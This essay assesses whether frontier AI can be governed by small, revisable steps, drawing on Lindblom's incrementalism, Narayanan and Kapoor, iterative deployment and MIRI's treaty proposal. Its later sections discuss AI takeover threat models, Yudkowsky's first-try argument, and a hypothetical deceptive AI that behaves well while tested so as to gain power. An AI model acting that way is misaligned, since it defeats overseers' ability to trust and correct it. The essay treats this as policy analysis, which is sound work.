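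The Moon programme faced a similar problem. Wernher von Braun's engineers wanted to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time, over a series of flights. George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, ordered them to fly the complete rocket on the first launch, because testing by stages would have taken more rockets and years than the programme could spare. The launch succeeded in November 1967, and the third Saturn V to fly carried a crew. Engineers had already run the stages many times on the ground, and these cheaper tests replaced some of the expensive flights.

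**Unequal control.** Lustick also observed, as *Assessing incrementalism* reports, that organisations are less likely to proceed by small steps when a single group dominates their decisions. This observation is about where the strategy occurs, but it also bears on where it works. *Assessing incrementalism* says partisan mutual adjustment needs a fair number of participants, with roughly similar resources and access to the points where decisions happen. They must also be willing to lose one round because they expect more to come. The paper adds that American defence policy has never worked like this, though the United States is otherwise the model for the theory.

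The Aral Sea in Soviet Central Asia is an example of what happens when the people who bear the results of one step cannot alter the next. From about 1960, Soviet planners took more and more water from the two rivers that feed the sea, mostly to grow cotton. The sea shrank year by year, and by the early 1980s it no longer supported commercial fishing. The change was gradual and people could see it in time to act, but the fishing towns had no power over the cotton targets.

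The requirement that most easily fails is that people accept a defeat as one round among many, because they won't do so on an issue they regard as fundamental. Lindblom wrote in 1959 that the two American parties agreed on fundamentals and differed only on relatively small points, and in 1963 he and Braybrooke credited much of the agreement among policy makers to a common culture. *Assessing incrementalism* finds these claims strange, given the social movements of the 1960s, the Vietnam War and the later culture wars.

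Lustick used his four propositions to help explain why some organisations in complex environments become centralised and planned. Dutch flood defence seems to fit. In February 1953 a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. A dike only slightly too low for a storm can fail completely, because water running over the top can wash it away. Surges of that size are also so rare that a local water board might wait a lifetime to test its dikes against one. The government set up a national committee, for which the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high to build the dikes by weighing the cost of construction against the expected losses from flooding. This came about as close to synoptic analysis as any government has managed on that scale. Even so, the plan changed after fishermen and conservationists opposed a dam across the Eastern Scheldt estuary in the 1970s.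 The government instead built a barrier with gates that stay open except in storms.

The conditions in this literature can be summarized as continuity, feedback and tolerance for error, though Dror, Schulman and Lustick did not draw up this list themselves. Continuity of problems comes from Dror. Feedback is information about the results of one step that arrives in time to alter the next, and a threshold can prevent it from arriving at all. Tolerance for error is how large a mistake people can still survive or reverse. It shrinks when an undertaking cannot be done in parts or when there is no money for a second attempt.

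### When feedback comes late

Feedback can be accurate and still arrive too late. As an illustration, take a hazard that doubles every D months. Let L be the number of months from the start of the trouble until a correction takes effect, including the time to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. Over that period the hazard grows by a factor of

growth before correction = 2^(L/D)

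| Correction takes (L) | Hazard doubles every (D) | Growth before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 2 times |
| 24 months | 4 months | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 times |
| 3 months | 4 months | about 1.7 times |

A government that needs two years to correct a mistake may manage well with a hazard that doubles every two years. If the hazard doubled every four months instead, it would grow to 64 times its original size by the time the same government corrected its mistake. Cutting the delay to 12 months would reduce that to 8 times, and cutting it to 3 months would keep the hazard at less than double its original size.

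A smaller first step adds little time when a hazard grows quickly. Suppose people can tolerate a hazard until it reaches ten times its initial size. That takes about 3.3 doublings, or about 80 months if the hazard doubles every 24 months but only about 13 if it doubles every 4. If the government starts with a step a tenth as large, and the hazard also starts a tenth as large, the hazard takes another 3.3 doublings to reach the same limit. In the fast case, that adds only about 13 months.

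The formula is crude, because few hazards keep doubling for long, and some corrections shrink the harm instead of only stopping its growth. Using it for AI policy would also require estimating both numbers. But it separates how fast a government acts from whether that is fast enough for the problem, two questions that people easily confuse.

Much of L is political. Lindblom complained in *Inquiry and Change* (1990) that enlightenment is like a train that stays on the track and makes all its stops but "arrives at each stop late" (quoted in *Lindblom's lament*). He blamed concentrated media, indoctrination, governments' monopolies on information, and social inequality, among other things, but not incrementalism. All of these causes narrow the options people consider. *Lindblom's lament* adds the pull of the status quo. Whatever the causes, a government may have the relevant facts for years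 before anyone proposes to act on them.

The response to ozone depletion is a fairly encouraging case. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The gases remain in the air for decades, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped. Most models predicted a slow, modest loss. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the main gases by half, then in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 to end it by 1996 in the richer countries. Each later agreement revised the previous one in light of new evidence, much as Lindblom recommended. This approach worked partly because only a few companies made the gases and substitutes were being developed. But thirteen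 years passed between the first warning and the first treaty requiring production cuts, which would have been far too long for a hazard that doubled every few months.

### Small steps that stick

Lindblom had another reason to think errors would stay manageable. In 1953, he and Dahl listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism. In 1959, he argued that a decision maker who moves often can remedy a past error sooner than one who takes large, widely spaced steps.

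*Assessing incrementalism* observes that Lindblom did not carefully distinguish remedying a decision from reversing it. In his 1965 example, a traffic engineer introduces a series of one-way streets to deal with congestion. If queues then form elsewhere, the engineer can remedy the problem with new traffic lights, or reverse the decision and restore two-way traffic. Reversal can be harder than taking down the signs, because by then shops may have rearranged their deliveries and residents of the quieter streets may have come to like them. Small decisions gain supporters, and anyone who wants to undo one has to deal with them. Political scientists call this path dependence, because earlier steps limit which later ones are possible.

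This is hard to reconcile with Lindblom's 1979 claim that small steps can add up to a large change and even "smuggle" changes into a political system. *Assessing incrementalism* accepts that every step in such a series could logically be reversible, but argues that going back, even one step at a time, gets harder in practice as the steps accumulate. A government could therefore take a series of steps, none of which looked irreversible, and end up in a position it can't leave.

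One way to avoid the problem is to set an end date in advance. In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre, in a trial set to finish at the end of July. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. The charge stopped on schedule, and in September the city's voters narrowly approved bringing it back, although most residents had opposed it before the trial. The end date kept the decision open, but it also gave the charge seven months to gain support, as *Assessing incrementalism* would lead one to expect.

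### A formal model and an experiment

After thirty years of this debate, Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, called the arguments "frustratingly inconclusive" and turned the informal theory into a formal model, partly to give critics a clearer target. Among other results, he derived some about two of Lindblom's less controversial ideas, seriality (attacking the same problem repeatedly) and redundancy (having several decision makers work on it). With the model, one can ask when each helps instead of defending or rejecting the whole strategy.

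A much simpler calculation than Bendor's gives some idea of what is at stake. Suppose that a share p of proposed changes would improve a policy by one unit, and that the rest would worsen it by one unit. Reviewers judge each proposal correctly with probability q, and the government adopts the ones they approve. The average gain per proposal is

p × q − (1 − p) × (1 − q) = p + q − 1

If 40 per cent of proposals are good and the reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time, the average gain is 0.2 units. Repeated attempts then produce steady progress, even though most of the proposals are bad. If the reviewers are right only 60 per cent of the time, the average gain is zero, and the government can keep trying indefinitely without making progress.

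Redundancy helps in that second case. If three reviewers are each right 60 per cent of the time, judge independently and decide by majority, their decision will be right about 65 per cent of the time, which is enough for slow progress. They are no better than one reviewer if they all rely on the same report.

The result also depends on mistakes doing no more harm than successes do good. If each bad change does five times as much harm as a good one does good, reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time produce an average loss of 0.28 units per proposal, instead of an average gain of 0.2. They would have to be right more than 88 per cent of the time to break even. Trial and error now makes things worse, even though the reviewers are as competent as before and the proposals are no worse, because the society can no longer absorb its errors easily.

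Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, complained that writers on incrementalism constantly mention limited information and complexity but often don't examine what they mean by either, which leaves their conclusions ambiguous. To study the effects of each more closely, Knott and colleagues ran experiments with two-person cooperative signalling games, in which the players want the same outcome and one player's moves can convey information that the other lacks. This design excludes conflicts of interest, which are hard to separate from ignorance in real politics. *Assessing incrementalism* places the study among attempts to test whether incremental decision making works under uncertainty.

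An invented example shows why limited information and complexity need separate treatment. A train and a bus meet at a station at ten past each hour, and 500 passengers a day make the connection. If both moved to twenty to the hour, the connection would suit a nearby college and 900 people would use it. If only one moved, most people would miss the connection and only 200 would make it. Each operator tries a new time alone, loses passengers and sensibly goes back. Both want the same thing and get prompt, accurate information about the results of their own trials. They keep the original time because the value of each one's choice depends on what the other does, so agreeing to move together would help them more than another year of separate trials.

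*Assessing incrementalism* criticises Lindblom's account of partisan mutual adjustment on similar grounds. In his account, participants react to one another much like colliding billiard balls. Members of a network, by contrast, exchange information and can learn from each other, which the article suggests may improve the chances of bold ideas.

### Replies to the critics

*Assessing incrementalism* names Andrew Weiss and Edward Woodhouse among those who tried to rebut the main criticisms of incrementalism. In their 1992 reply, they questioned four long-standing charges: that incrementalism has no goals, that it is conservative, that it applies only to a limited range of problems and that it is hostile to analysis. They also thought the debate had neglected the more useful question of how people could become better incrementalists, given that they seldom understand complex social problems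 well.

People can alter some of the conditions that Dror and Lustick list, as well as check whether a problem meets them before choosing a method. Scientists did so with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might cause disease. At a meeting at Asilomar in California the following February, they agreed on safeguards that grew stricter with the estimated risk, including the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience accumulated. Trial and error became reasonable because the researchers had first made it likely that an error would stay in the laboratory.

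This has limits. Nobody could have made a small Apollo programme, and the Dutch couldn't make storm surges more frequent in order to learn from them. The researchers at Asilomar also had to suspect a danger before they could contain it, and relatively few laboratories could use their technique at the time.

Bendor's 2015 essay, which found that the parts of disjointed incrementalism had outlived the strategy as a whole, suggests another way to handle the critics' conditions. In *Jonathan Bendor*, an article for Stanford's business school, Clausen (2015) quotes him as saying, "There aren't just two fixed methods of decision making". Bendor instead recommends a toolkit of methods that people can use separately or together, including dividing a problem into parts, searching near the status quo, making repeated small changes, using several minds and imitating organisations that already do well.

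Clausen illustrates the toolkit with a hypothetical hospital whose patients miss appointments. An administrator, a statistician, a doctor and perhaps a nurse form a team, which a patient and a receptionist may join later. Subcommittees study the reminders, the reasons for missed visits and the practices of other hospitals. They find that reminders work better when sent 24 hours ahead than 72, and that some patients need childcare, which the hospital then provides on site.

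The hospital is very well suited to small steps because missed appointments are much the same problem from one month to the next, the results of a change show up within weeks, and a badly timed reminder does little harm. Where these conditions do not hold, different circumstances rule out different tools. A threshold makes repeated small changes dangerous, but a team facing one can still divide the problem, consult people with different knowledge, and look for somebody who has already crossed a similar threshold. If there is money for only one attempt, several people can still examine the plan before anyone carries it out.

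Lindblom defended incrementalism more combatively. He argued that large plans face the same ignorance as small steps, so a problem that defeats incrementalism will probably defeat its rivals too. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a summary of his views for transport planners, describes disjointed incrementalism as a "deliberate, designed incompleteness". On this view, no analysis is complete, and incrementalists deliberately leave out what others often omit by accident.

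Some of the evidence supports him. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, major policy changes are more likely to last and to work when they rest on long experience, as Hayes's breakthroughs do. A new or rapidly changing problem offers little such experience, so the circumstances that weaken the case for small steps often weaken the case for a grand plan too. The same article describes incrementalism as a form of what the economist Thomas Sowell called systemic rationality, in which good results come more from interaction than from anybody's explicit reasoning. That is a fair description of how a minimum wage or a budget is set, but it is less persuasive for the Aral Sea, where the process left out the people who knew most about the damage.

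Apollo does not fit Lindblom's reply very well. Kennedy committed the country to a landing more than a year before NASA decided which kind of spacecraft to use, and the plan succeeded. But it had advantages that are rarely found in social policy, including a single goal that anyone could check, well-established physics, a great deal of money and a rival to beat.

The reply also compares only a small step and a large plan. A government that doesn't know where a threshold lies can also leave a wide margin before it, postpone a step until it has better measurements, or pay for protection it may never need. The Dutch committee did not know when the next great surge would come or exactly how high it would be, but it recommended dikes for central Holland that could withstand a storm expected about once in 10,000 years.

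## The view that frontier AI can be governed by small steps

Four years before Lindblom's article, the mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons and other dangerous technology in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* magazine. He argued that industrial societies had absorbed earlier shocks by spreading over more territory and were now running out of room. He considered two obvious remedies and set both aside.

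One remedy was to ban the worst technologies. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to separate them for long. Military secrecy attempts this, and he thought it could work for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, and countries would have to settle most of their disputes before an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist. The other remedy was to abolish war. He would have preferred that, but the revulsion against war after 1918 had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. He concluded that the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* has since applied the phrase to AI.

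His reasoning partly matched Lindblom's. He wrote that most first guesses about how a technology will change politics and society are wrong. His guesses about technology were not much more accurate. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be altering the climate on purpose.

But Lindblom's steps do not have to be correct, because the next step can repair them. If 100 decisions in a row all have to be right, and decision makers get each one right 99 per cent of the time, their chance of getting all of them right is about 37 per cent. Von Neumann also described a world in which technology was accelerating and a minor invention could decide a war before anyone devised a countermeasure. Dror and Lustick would later expect small steps to fail in such circumstances. Von Neumann recommended them because he saw nothing better, which is a fairly weak endorsement.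 Anyone who claims more for small steps in AI policy has to show that the circumstances are more favourable than those of nuclear weapons in 1955.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that frontier AI can be governed by small steps. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control of them.

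They begin with speed. A new AI method does not change a factory on the day a laboratory announces it. Somebody has to build a product with it, and then people have to change how they work. American factory owners could buy electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because the gains came only after they redesigned their buildings and the jobs inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. (Those figures are now more than two years old.)

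Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Self-driving cars developed gradually, with each improvement letting them drive in somewhat harder conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. The car companies needed more than two decades because they could not safely make each trial much bigger than the last. Their process was close to Lindblom's trial and revised trial, with tolerance for error limiting the size of each step.

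Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from use. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Thieves who stole a dangerous model from a laboratory could use it without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely but want to stop power from growing with them. Engineers can give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and have it shut down automatically when it crosses a set limit. Organisations would also let a system make important decisions only after it had proved reliable on less important ones. For example, if a company's robot stole paperclips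 after being told to hurry, the company would redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

They also doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They gave little weight to tests in which AI tried to talk people into donating a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate anyway. An AI system could therefore become far better than any human fundraiser without refuting their prediction about persuasion.

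Their policy advice starts from uncertainty about how AI will develop. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no set of similar past events or precise model that could show which estimate is right. They prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast proves right, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Their general aim is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit powerful AI to a few actors, partly because a single leaked model can undo it.

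Most of this advice fits the context of small changes and poor understanding. It would adjust existing institutions and spread the work among many regulators, and several of the measures are meant mainly to provide better information for the next decision.

### The 2026 restatement

In May 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI was changing the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan treat slow diffusion as evidence against sudden mass unemployment but not against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society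 has prepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have worked for years on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The early internet was still a painful time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI may upset the balance again, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They accept that restricting the most advanced models might help for a while. But they estimate that those models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, so they would rather spend the time and money on defences.

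They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by whether it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The export controls on two of Anthropic's models a month later come fairly close to that description.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking their approach requires. Resilience would require Congress to fund defences, agencies to cooperate, and many schools and small organisations to act on warnings. When they wrote, even measures that both sides of the debate supported, such as transparency rules and audits, had produced no concrete federal action. Resilience can fail through inaction, a problem Lindblom wrote little about.

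### Iterative deployment

AI companies make a similar argument for iterative deployment, their term for releasing systems in stages, watching how people use them and correcting problems as they appear. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It withheld the largest version at first for fear of misuse, released progressively larger versions over nine months, and published the largest in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 the company argued that gradual releases give the public and governments time to adapt, and make it less likely that anyone will have only one chance to get things right.

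Some faults do seem to appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected conversations of that length. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns within about ten days of the February 2023 launch, then relaxed the limit in stages.

Microsoft could do this because it ran the chatbot on its own computers, whereas OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. Each company decided for itself how large its next step should be and whether the last one had gone well. Competition gives companies a reason to take larger steps and to judge past ones leniently. Iterative deployment provides the trial and error Lindblom described, but not, by itself, the independent watchdogs he relied on.

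### Provisional rules for a complex system

Another argument for revisable rules comes from complexity theory, which studies systems whose overall behaviour is hard to infer because of how their parts interact. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) classifies AI as such a system. New abilities can appear unpredictably as models grow, the output of one model ends up in the training data of the next, and a defect in a widely used model can spread to products built on it.

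Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators keep revising rules as information arrives, and they see early versions of this in existing frameworks. The EU can change certain parts of its AI Act without passing a new act, and the US standards agency NIST calls its risk framework a "living document". None of the four frameworks they compare specifies what information should trigger a revision. They see advantages in this, because nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But the omission also allows a regulator to collect feedback for years without acting on it.

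The regulator would also have to measure the right things. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes an invented case in which a regulator requires bias audits for high-risk software, such as programs that screen job applicants. Firms respond by splitting their software into components that each fall below the threshold. They comply on paper, but the components together still discriminate, and smaller firms that can't afford the restructuring leave the market. A regulator who counted compliant firms would conclude that the rule had worked. The paper therefore recommends measuring outcomes across the whole system and testing rules in simulations first.

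These proposals resemble Lindblom's approach with better instruments, but Kolt and colleagues also want governments to be able to intervene early and on a large scale when harm could cascade, even if the evidence is incomplete. They argue that in such cases delay multiplies the damage, while the drawbacks of acting early often grow only additively.

Whether to wait for better evidence depends partly on how fast the harm would grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs $1 million a month and would prevent a failure if the danger is real. If the failure's monthly cost would start at $1 million and double each month, waiting six months saves $6 million but risks $63 million, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real is below about 10 per cent. If the failure would cost a steady $1 million a month, waiting is worthwhile unless the danger is certain. Complexity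 theory therefore supports frequent revision in general, but also large, early action wherever harm spreads by itself.

### A framework that draws on Lindblom

These arguments resemble Lindblom's but do not depend on his. Von Neumann wrote before him, Narayanan and Kapoor reason largely from the history of technology, and Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity research in fields such as public health and climate policy.

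*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026) explicitly draws on Lindblom for the idea that governments revise AI policy in stages, and adds two tests. The first is whether a revision changes what institutions do or only restates earlier commitments. The second is whether the public consequences of a policy feed back in any way to the people who decide it.

The researchers applied the framework to North Carolina's use of AI in its own agencies, a very different setting from frontier AI. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina's agencies must keep inventories of their AI systems and notify people the systems may affect, but a person who receives no notice cannot enforce that duty. The researchers also found no AI-specific right in force to challenge a decision or have it corrected, although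 general rights of appeal still apply. One council member reported hearing more from vendors than from constituents.

Gaikwad and colleagues conclude that the case only partly meets Lindblom's assumption that decision makers learn from each step, because the available routes for complaint determine whose experience reaches decision makers. They also cite a 2024 federal memorandum as an example of how easily a provisional rule can lose a protection. The memorandum told agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements.

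### What the view needs to be true

The case for small steps depends on AI's problems changing slowly enough that past experience still applies. Slow adoption by hospitals and employers would do much to keep that change slow, but only for harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they accept in their 2026 reply that misuse can move faster than the economy. Even if they are right that adoption will be slow, their argument does not cover all of frontier AI governance.

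Governing by small steps also requires usable feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars in this respect and others to resemble social media. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about which social harms to blame on social media feeds, and regulators have been slow to act on any of them.

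A deceptive AI system would cause worse trouble. If it behaved well in minor tasks only because its developers were testing it, each success would encourage them to give it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a system's internals and using other AI to detect it. They count on developers granting responsibility gradually as a safeguard, but if the detection methods failed, this would help a deceptive system gain power.

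Finally, people have to be able to survive and correct their mistakes. Resilience is meant to make this possible, much as the safeguards agreed at Asilomar made errors in genetic research easier to contain. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour the open release of models, which is very hard to reverse. They acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. A government that changed course could ban further releases, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

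## The view that advanced AI is a large change that is poorly understood

A government that cannot retrieve a downloaded model can still defend itself against the people who misuse it. Other writers worry that no defence could stop superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In Braybrooke and Lindblom's terms, the creation of superintelligence would belong with wars, crises and grand opportunities.

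On this view, advanced AI is a large change because a system better than people at every kind of mental work could take over much of what they do in economies, laboratories and armies, and might permanently take control from them. It is also poorly understood. A model's behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers set by automated training, not from code that developers write line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Even specialists disagreed widely about the danger in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. Of the respondents, who came from leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, and the rest gave a lower figure.

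### The first-try argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky had earlier written, in *AGI Ruin*, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The argument concerns alignment, the problem of giving an AI system aims that are compatible with people's own. It runs roughly as follows:

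1. A superintelligence whose aims conflict with human survival could defeat any attempt to correct it, so people would not get a second try.
2. Until such a system exists, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat correction.
3. Methods that work on the weaker systems may well fail on the stronger one.
4. Developers understand AI too poorly to foresee those failures in any other way.
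5. The first attempt will therefore very probably fail, and nobody will be able to repair it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If methods transferred reliably from weak systems to stronger ones, developers could make all their mistakes on the weak systems and have a working method by the time they needed one.

Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends this premise mainly with cases from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those months. Being able to send corrections does not remove the problem. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a battery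 software update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates.

An AI system poses a difficulty that a space probe does not, because it may be able to tell whether misbehaving would succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which both an honest person and a patient thief would repay.

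Yudkowsky's view is that gradual progress does not answer the argument. The German army crossed the Ardennes in 1940 one battalion at a time, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first battalion and the last. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise argues that, however smoothly AI progresses, people still have to generalise from systems whose failures they can survive to one whose failure would kill them.

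These cases show that transfer can fail, but not how often. NASA's lessons from Apollo's partial tests did transfer to the first landing. Yudkowsky would answer that NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly and still lost Mars Observer, while AI developers know far less about what happens inside their models.

Many critics accept that there may be a critical first try. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, objects that people can still learn a lot from trial and error before it. Another commenter there concludes that the dispute is about how much of that learning transfers, and that Yudkowsky's essay does not settle this. To see why the amount matters, suppose a superintelligence could have 20 independent faults, any one of them fatal. Nobody has measured how likely work on weaker systems is to find and fix each fault, but if the probability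 is 95 per cent, the chance of fixing all 20 is about 36 per cent. If it is 99.5 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent.

The first premise is also open to question. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. That point might never come if many people and systems kept one another in check. A review in *Lawfare* finds that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

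The case for treating superintelligence as a large, poorly understood change requires only that the danger be serious and that nobody know how well the lessons transfer. Most of these critics seem to grant both points, and the case doesn't depend on the 98 per cent figure.

### Halting development by treaty

People who hold this view disagree about how to respond. Some want governments to stop the technology. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills for a ban in the United States and Britain, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes one that would make the ban permanent.

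Treaty proposals date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drafted a global moratorium that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a more detailed draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly.

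The draft measures training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover new runs of that size. People could keep using existing models.

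To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, someone secretly using 16 of them would make slow progress, taking about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

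Controlling chips would not be enough, because better algorithms do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring altogether. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine inspection, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They think it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

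A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members would therefore use export controls and sanctions against holdouts, and could escalate to disrupting a project in other ways.

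The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, agreement that its methods work, and a single project under global monitoring. The proposal acknowledges that during the halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some of the new powers could help authoritarian governments. It also acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

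They reject Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred alternative of building defences and adapting. They think some new weapons will be cheap to use and too hard to defend against, and that attackers may succeed first even where defenders would eventually win. They also oppose waiting to pause until later, because once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive inspection. By this reasoning, the draft's limit of 10^24 operations is already less strict in effect than when it was proposed. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate since then, a training run at the limit now achieves about what 3 × 10^24 operations achieved at the time.

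The treaty would be a very large political change intended to keep the technical change small. The pause before Asilomar had the same aim, but the treaty would last far longer and cover far more.

### Raising understanding first

Another group, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), wants to make the large change with an understanding of its effects. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they describe a system with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee requires a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that supplies a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee does not cover relevant effects that the world model omits.

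One current proposal of this kind is the "Scientist AI" described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Before training, software would label ordinary sources as claims that somebody made. A web page calling a drug safe would enter the data as "this author wrote that the drug is safe", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This labelling should keep the system from adopting the aims of the people whose writing it learns from.

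Training would push the system towards the best probability estimates the data support, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. In use, a guardrail would withhold any answer that the system estimated would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

That leaves an obvious gap, since a system with hidden aims could underestimate the harm from its own answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how likely training is to produce such a system:

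chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, the possible predictors can be sorted into groups whose members have about the same error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000.

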